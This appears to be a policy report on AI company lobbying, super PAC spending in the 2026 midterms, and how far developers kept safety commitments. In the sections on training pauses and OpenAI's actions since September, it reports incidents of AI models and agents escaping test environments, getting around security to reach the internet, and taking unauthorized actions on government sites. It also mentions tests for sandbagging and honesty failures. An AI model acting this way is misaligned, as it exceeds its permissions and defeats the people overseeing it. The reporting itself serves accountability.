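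A company can have good reasons to want one national law. The same model serves customers in every state, and a small developer might not be able to afford to comply with 50 sets of rules. That argument is weaker for rules on catastrophic risk, because few states had any and New York had rewritten its law to resemble California's. Congress was also unlikely to pass national rules soon. As late as September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

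OpenAI's position has become easier to defend because its June 2026 agenda paired federal preemption of state laws with mandatory federal testing, instead of the voluntary cooperation it offered in 2025. Google also sought preemption in 2025, without proposing a licensing system to replace the state laws.

Anthropic wavered on state AI laws in its draft bill of October 2026, but in November Amodei again favoured letting states go further than federal law. Parekh notes that this put him at odds with the Trump administration, which had issued an executive order to curtail state AI laws. Amodei also offered his principles as a guide for state and foreign legislators, so he was not asking them to wait for Congress.

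### What the companies spend on lobbying

Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Amazon spent $17.89 million, Alphabet $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million. Nvidia spent $4.9 million, seven times its 2024 total.

OpenAI and Anthropic spend less on lobbying than Google and Microsoft, but their spending is growing quickly. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI almost doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*. In the third quarter, Meta spent $5.9 million, again the most among the big technology companies, according to Gold's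 *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier.

These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, so Meta's and Google's include lobbying on issues such as privacy and competition law. They leave out state lobbying and most advertising. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter, more than half for Alphabet and Meta.

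Federal disclosure forms name the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed, but a company does not have to say which side it took. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on in the second quarter. Anthropic wants stricter export controls and Nvidia wants looser ones, so their combined spending does not measure support for either policy. For the same reason, a campaigner's claim to Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation" is too strong.

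### The 2026 midterm elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Some accounts give a total of $250 million, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of that to the cryptocurrency industry.

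The largest AI groups had very different donors.

| Group | Money from a company | Money from executives and investors | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | OpenAI is not among the main donors | $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and at least $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws |
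| Public First | $20 million from Anthropic to an associated nonprofit | $1 million from Amodei | Stronger safeguards |
| Meta's state committees | About $65 million from Meta | None needed | State politicians who favour the AI industry |

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes Leading the Future as backed by OpenAI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) is more precise, naming the company's president and its investors as the backers. The Brockmans' gifts reflect their own wishes, not necessarily a decision by OpenAI's board. But Brockman also signed the White House accord for OpenAI, and Goldman reports that people consider Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, a force behind Leading the Future. A legislator could therefore reasonably fear that opposing OpenAI would bring the group's money into a race.

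Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its gift on elections, as Sledge notes. This limits the company's direct role, but a gift that pays for an organisation's other work can free up other donors' money for campaigns.

The main contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in which Bores ran. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. So a group that OpenAI's president funded tried to defeat a candidate who helped write the RAISE Act, months after OpenAI had welcomed the act. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

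The two networks spent about two-fifths of their $50.7 million in primary spending on that race, according to Sledge's figures. They were much more cautious after that. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races, and Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

In the competitive November race where the industry spent the most, its candidate lost. American Mission, which is Leading the Future's Republican arm, and another committee that supports data centres spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. American Mission's candidate in Montana's 1st District also conceded.

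Some candidates backed by Public First also lost. In Florida's 25th District, its Republican arm spent about $857,000 supporting Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported. In Nebraska, Public First backed Senator Pete Ricketts, who won.

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Democrats won both houses of Congress that year, and most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. The results are better evidence that the money could not overcome a bad year for Republicans than that voters chose one AI policy over another. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million.

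The $79 million does not include Meta's spending, because that money went to state elections. Meta set up one committee for California, and others to support candidates of both parties in other states. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, found that groups on both sides of the debate were spending on state elections. There appears to be no public tally of how all of Meta's candidates did.

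### Research on how AI companies influence policy

Kevin Wei, then affiliated with the research organisation RAND, and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked what regulatory capture would look like in American AI policy, which companies had influence, and how they exerted it.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academics, for example through research funding, and nine mentioned control of information that officials need. The interviewees worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or too much emphasis on some goals over others. Sacks, by contrast, fears that the leading companies will obtain strict rules to keep out competitors.

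The study shows what well-placed people believe, but interviews cannot measure how often these methods change a law. The researchers finished before most of the money described above had arrived. Still, their findings suggest that lobbying budgets understate the companies' influence. For example, disclosure forms don't record when Amodei publishes an essay and senators discuss pacing a week later.

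The White House's consultation on its AI plan in spring 2025 drew more than 10,000 comments. OpenAI and Google both asked for limits on state laws and protection for their ability to train on copyrighted material. Anthropic asked for neither. It wanted stricter chip controls, government testing of models, and better security at AI laboratories.

The finished plan gave each side some of what it wanted. It directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funds, and it supported model testing and better enforcement of chip controls. This does not prove that the filings influenced the plan, because officials may already have favoured these policies.

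Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the midterms. The figure shows how much access to politics a few donors can afford. But the total combines gifts from companies with gifts from individuals, and it counts Anthropic and Andreessen together although they funded opposing campaigns.

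### Which developers oppose binding rules

Anthropic's record mostly fits a company that wants regulation but objects to particular provisions. It specified its objections to SB 1047, changed its view after legislators responded, and endorsed SB 53 before it became law. But its objections have usually concerned enforcement. In 2024 it opposed penalties before harm had occurred, in 2025 Clark criticised the RAISE Act's fines, and the October 2026 draft would have made the government prove an imminent danger in court. Legislators should expect Anthropic to support a safety law while trying to weaken the parts that punish or stop a company. Amodei's November outline departs from that pattern because it would let the government block a training run. Anthropic's lobbying on the bills now in Congress will show whether its position has really changed.

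OpenAI's record up to 2025 looks much more like general opposition to binding safety rules. It had a plausible reason for each position, but it opposed SB 1047 even after the amendments, tried to make its existing commitments count as compliance in California, and asked for preemption in return for voluntary cooperation. It welcomed SB 53 and the RAISE Act only once they had passed or lost their strictest provisions. Its support in 2026 for compulsory testing and four California bills is a real change, but Parekh points out that when Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on AI capabilities on 30 November, they did not propose that governments enforce them. OpenAI could settle much of the doubt by endorsing a federal bill that leaves stronger state laws in place.

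Google also fits the pattern of general opposition in the United States. It opposed SB 1047, sought preemption, and does not appear to have endorsed any binding American law on frontier safety before it passed. Hassabis's plan for compulsory tests is the main evidence against this, but Google has not asked Congress to enact it.

Meta shows the same pattern more openly. Zuckerberg says each lab should set its own pace, and Meta spends its own money supporting politicians who are likely to agree. Policymakers can therefore expect Meta to lobby for that position, even if they dislike it.

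Microsoft proposed AI licences in 2023, but two years later its lobbyists reportedly supported a ban on state AI laws that included no federal licence to replace them. Microsoft could argue that licensing is the national government's job, but it has not campaigned as hard for a licensing bill.

Musk meets the hardest part of the test because he backed SB 1047 before its outcome was known. But one bill isn't enough to establish how SpaceXAI would respond to the next one.

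## Safety promises: which were kept, changed or dropped

The leading American developers have been making safety promises to governments since 2023, so these promises provide a longer record than positions on individual bills. That record is the best available evidence of how reliable the promises of autumn 2026 are. The companies have generally kept promises to test their models and publish the results, though often late or only in part. They have been much quicker to rewrite promises to stop.

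### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. xAI is not on the list. The signatories promised to:

- attack their own models to find dangers, and let outsiders do the same (red-teaming)
- share information about risks with governments and each other
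- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- research the risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could have ignored it for a slightly weaker model. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

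In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared all 16 signatories' promises with what each had published by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored all 480 cases separately and agreed on 363 (76%). The whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement, since the companies had promised things like "advancing privacy" without saying what would count as doing so.

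The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. Apple met four. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on meeting such commitments.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and only Anthropic documented a programme to detect threats from its own staff. The average score for rewarding people who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated media, averaging 92%, but half of them made no models that produce sound or images, and most of that half passed automatically.

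A zero may mean only that a company published nothing. Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure of security measures could help thieves. Some points were generous. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. The scores also don't show that the promises changed anybody's behaviour. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they would have done so anyway to attract customers.

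### Bletchley, Seoul and the late safety reports

At Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

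The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at the Seoul summit the next month. According to the UK government's summary, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", but each company decides for itself how much risk is too much. A company that raises its own limit can therefore keep developing a more dangerous model without breaking its promise.

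Most of the leading American developers met the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in time. xAI produced a draft that month and said it would finish within three months, but it took until August. In the meantime it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, and published the model's safety documentation about six weeks later.

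Google had a framework but was slow to report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later, with fuller results after that. Google said that the March version was experimental and that a detailed report would come with the full release. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI made a similar distinction in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. Both companies used their own labels for models to decide when the promise applied.

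Google has since improved its reporting. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out in October, within about a month of the model's release. It covers biological, chemical and cyber risks, testing by independent outsiders, and whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms in them. By then, laws in California and the EU required frontier developers to document such risks, so the improvement is only weak evidence that Google would report as promptly without a law.

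### What independent raters found in 2026

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. A panel of experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

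The companies did better on information sharing and governance than on existential safety, which covers how well a company is prepared to control far more capable AI. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing and a B for governance, but no company got more than a D+ for existential safety, and six of the nine failed it.

These grades partly reflect the institute's own views. It organised the 2023 pause letter, so a company that opposes a pause would probably dispute what counts as adequate preparation. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model works in practice.

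The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This is their most useful finding for judging promises, and anyone can check it without relying on the grades by comparing the old and new texts.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It set up a team for the work under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it was integrating the work into its other research. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the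 team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it promised a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, an amount that would stay fixed while the company grew. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, that amount would have been 6.7% of the total by July 2024 and 0.7% by July 2026. Taken literally, the promise does not expire until July 2027, and OpenAI could still argue that work elsewhere in the company counts towards it. But OpenAI does not appear to have published the figures needed to tell whether it is keeping the promise.

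Wang and colleagues nonetheless gave OpenAI the highest score, using evidence from up to seven months after the team closed. The White House commitments did not include the compute pledge, so breaking it could not directly lower OpenAI's score, though the company did lose the point for empowering its safety teams. A company can therefore score well on a broad checklist while breaking the one promise that would have taken computing power away from its products.

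### Clauses that let a company follow its rivals

Several safety frameworks allow the developer to relax its rules if a competitor goes ahead without similar ones. Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 framework that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because doing so would add little to the risk. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers took them too.

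In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard does little good if customers, including malicious ones, can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But the company that wants to relax its rules also judges whether its rival's safeguards are worse, usually without seeing them. If several developers have such clauses, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to announce any change is valuable because it gives regulators and competitors a chance to dispute the judgement.

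OpenAI's safety framework was tested in September 2026, when the company said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. This meant Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards and released the model two days later. Its original 2023 framework would have barred further development of a model still rated Critical after safeguards, and would have barred release of one rated above "medium". The 2025 version asks whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Astra's release may satisfy both versions, but the newer one gives the company much more room for judgement.

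### Anthropic's revised scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the best-known promise to stop training. In it, Anthropic set capability thresholds and promised not to continue training past one without the matching safeguards. In May 2025 the company followed the policy at some disadvantage to itself, releasing Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the policy's security standard so that it no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders.

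In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that more flexible responses replaced the fixed trigger. A board member wrote that the company would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive told TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". TIME also reported that Anthropic would still consider a delay if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

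Anthropic's explanation is consistent with what its leaders say about competition, and the company publicly announced the change. A fixed trigger also had a weakness, since a company under pressure might interpret its tests generously to avoid setting it off. But the original promise was meant to hold when competition made it hard to keep. Anthropic withdrew it because of competition, before outsiders could see whether it would ever have stopped a training run.

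In the autumn, Anthropic said its models had met its threshold for dramatically speeding up AI research, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Under the old policy, the company would have had to stop unless it already had the required safeguards, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did. The new policy allowed its leaders to decide what to do.

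### Models withheld and training paused

Developers have also held back models they could have sold. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse, but it had no commercial product at the time, so the delay cost it little. Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to about forty companies. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access through a contractor the same day, so withholding a model from the public does not guarantee that only approved users can reach it.

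The restriction lasted about two months in practice. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. It topped every major benchmark and briefly gave Anthropic a clear lead in public models, according to The Next Web. Four days earlier, the company had published its paper calling for a coordinated slowdown. Releasing a version with better safeguards fits Anthropic's promises about misuse, but it also put pressure on the competitors it was asking to slow down.

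Both companies paused some training that summer after their models got into systems they should not have reached. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks. By OpenAI's own figures, most of the computing power it took from Astra-class models went to other models.

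Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one involving Claude Mythos 5, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Teams it had moved to security work had to meet set criteria before returning to their usual jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Using criteria is better than setting a fixed number of weeks, because people go back when they have fixed the problem.

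Both companies paused after embarrassing accidents, when carrying on could have damaged their reputations further or exposed them to lawsuits. No framework appears to have forced either to pause. The pauses show that the companies can stop a training run at short notice, despite competition they often describe as overwhelming. The pauses are weaker evidence that either company would stop for long before anything had gone wrong.

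### Customers and contracts turned away

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate. An executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4%. The decision matched the policy Anthropic was urging on Washington and made distillation harder for Chinese competitors. OpenAI had begun blocking access to its developer service from China in July 2024, based on the user's location rather than the company's ownership.

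Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War was riskier. The company had worked closely with the military, and in July 2025 it won a contract that made Claude the first frontier model on classified government networks. In February 2026, the department demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the limits as a way to make a close military relationship look better, but if that were their only purpose, Anthropic could have dropped them when the department demanded it.

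Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* says the deal left room for surveillance of Americans, but Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Either way, Anthropic's refusal probably did little to change how the military uses AI, because the military quickly found another supplier.

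That same week, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training. It was evidently much more willing to risk revenue than to risk its place among the leading AI developers.

Other developers have moved away from earlier limits on military work. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and a colleague justified the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute flagged the industry's turn to military work as an emerging risk.

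### What OpenAI has done since September

Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models within about ten days of Amodei's essay of 12 September. They had probably finished the models before he published it, so the releases are weak evidence of whether the companies meant to slow down. Their decisions about later models are better evidence.

On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI now writes "explicit safety cases" before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly, as Constantin reports in *Sam Altman* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Older frameworks concentrated on the release of finished models, so writing safety cases before training could fill an important gap. But if nobody outside the company reads a safety case, it can prevent an unsafe training run only if the company rejects its own argument.

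Eleven days later OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second halt in three months. It had just disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In one case, agents found free information on the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gives another reason for the pause: an internal model had got around security measures to reach the internet. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

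OpenAI then called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. This is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour since September, because the company acted on its own test results when it had a nearly finished product and competitors were about to release theirs. It lost the time it took to prepare a version that could pass, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a generation of models.

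On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there was reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The limits do not exist, so nobody can yet keep or break that promise.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic has kept the clearest promise made in September, which was to give embedded evaluators access. Amodei writes that the company has begun working with them. Altman promised the same access, but OpenAI's progress is less clear.

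On 30 November Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company will use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, which makes it better evidence of willingness to slow down than the summer pauses were.

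Constantin also reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve, and that this has delayed some launches. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior technical leaders. Skilled researchers are scarce, so moving them may be a bigger sacrifice for the company than the six weeks.

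Under the new waiting rule, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable until 14 days after training it. Safety and security staff may use it at once. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new frontier model every 120 days and could make no progress on the next one during the wait, a 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 134 days and slow the company by about 10%. A 60-day wait would slow it by 33% and a 90-day wait by 43%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

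A short trial makes sense for a company whose competitors have no waiting period, and Amodei says it may grow longer. But two weeks is short enough to fit around other work, so Anthropic will learn little about what happens when researchers have to go without their best tool for a whole quarter. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could end them without breaking a promise.

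*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This makes the announcement a weaker signal than if investors had punished it, although Anthropic could not have been sure how they would react. The company was also under pressure from former supporters. Earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day it listed its shares.

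### Google and SpaceXAI

Google sped up its releases. The head of its DeepMind division said in late September that Gemini 4 was close, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. APPSO's *给Gemini道歉，请自觉排队* (2026) lists the releases that followed: Gemini 4 Argon, then Carbon at the end of October, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's progress to self-improvement on 29 November, the day before Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

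Hassabis endorsed only the direction of Amodei's essay, so Google has not broken a promise. Google was also behind its competitors when they called for a slowdown, and a company that is catching up advances the frontier less than the leader does. That excuse became weaker when Carbon took first place on a widely used ranking of overall ability. Google does not appear to have announced a training delay or a waiting period since September.

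In February and March 2026, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta allowed one important kind of outside check. They gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). xAI did not take part.

Musk's company, SpaceXAI, has the least on record. It signed the White House accord but does not appear to have announced a delay, a waiting period or embedded evaluators since Musk endorsed Amodei's essay.

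### What outsiders can check

Most of the new promises apply to what happens during training, which outsiders can rarely see, though they can easily see whether a company has released a model or published a report.

| Promise or act | What the public can see | What only someone inside can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | The company's announcement and the date of its next release | When training starts, and what the chips do until then |
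| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Almost nothing | Which projects use the new model in its first two weeks |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anything they are free to publish | Whether they can see everything they ask for |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Any that the company publishes | Whether a weak case has ever stopped a training run |
| OpenAI's training pause | The company's statements | How long it lasted, and whether other training grew |
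| OpenAI's cancelled launch | That GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out in October | The full test results |
| Google's safety reports | The reports and their dates | Whether they leave out unfavourable results |

Evaluators with access to computing records could confirm most of the items in the last column within days. They could look up when a large training run began, how much computing power went to other models, and which staff used a new model during the waiting period. They could do this without publishing the model's weights or explaining how Anthropic trained it. The first good opportunity comes in January, when Anthropic must either start its postponed training run or extend the delay.
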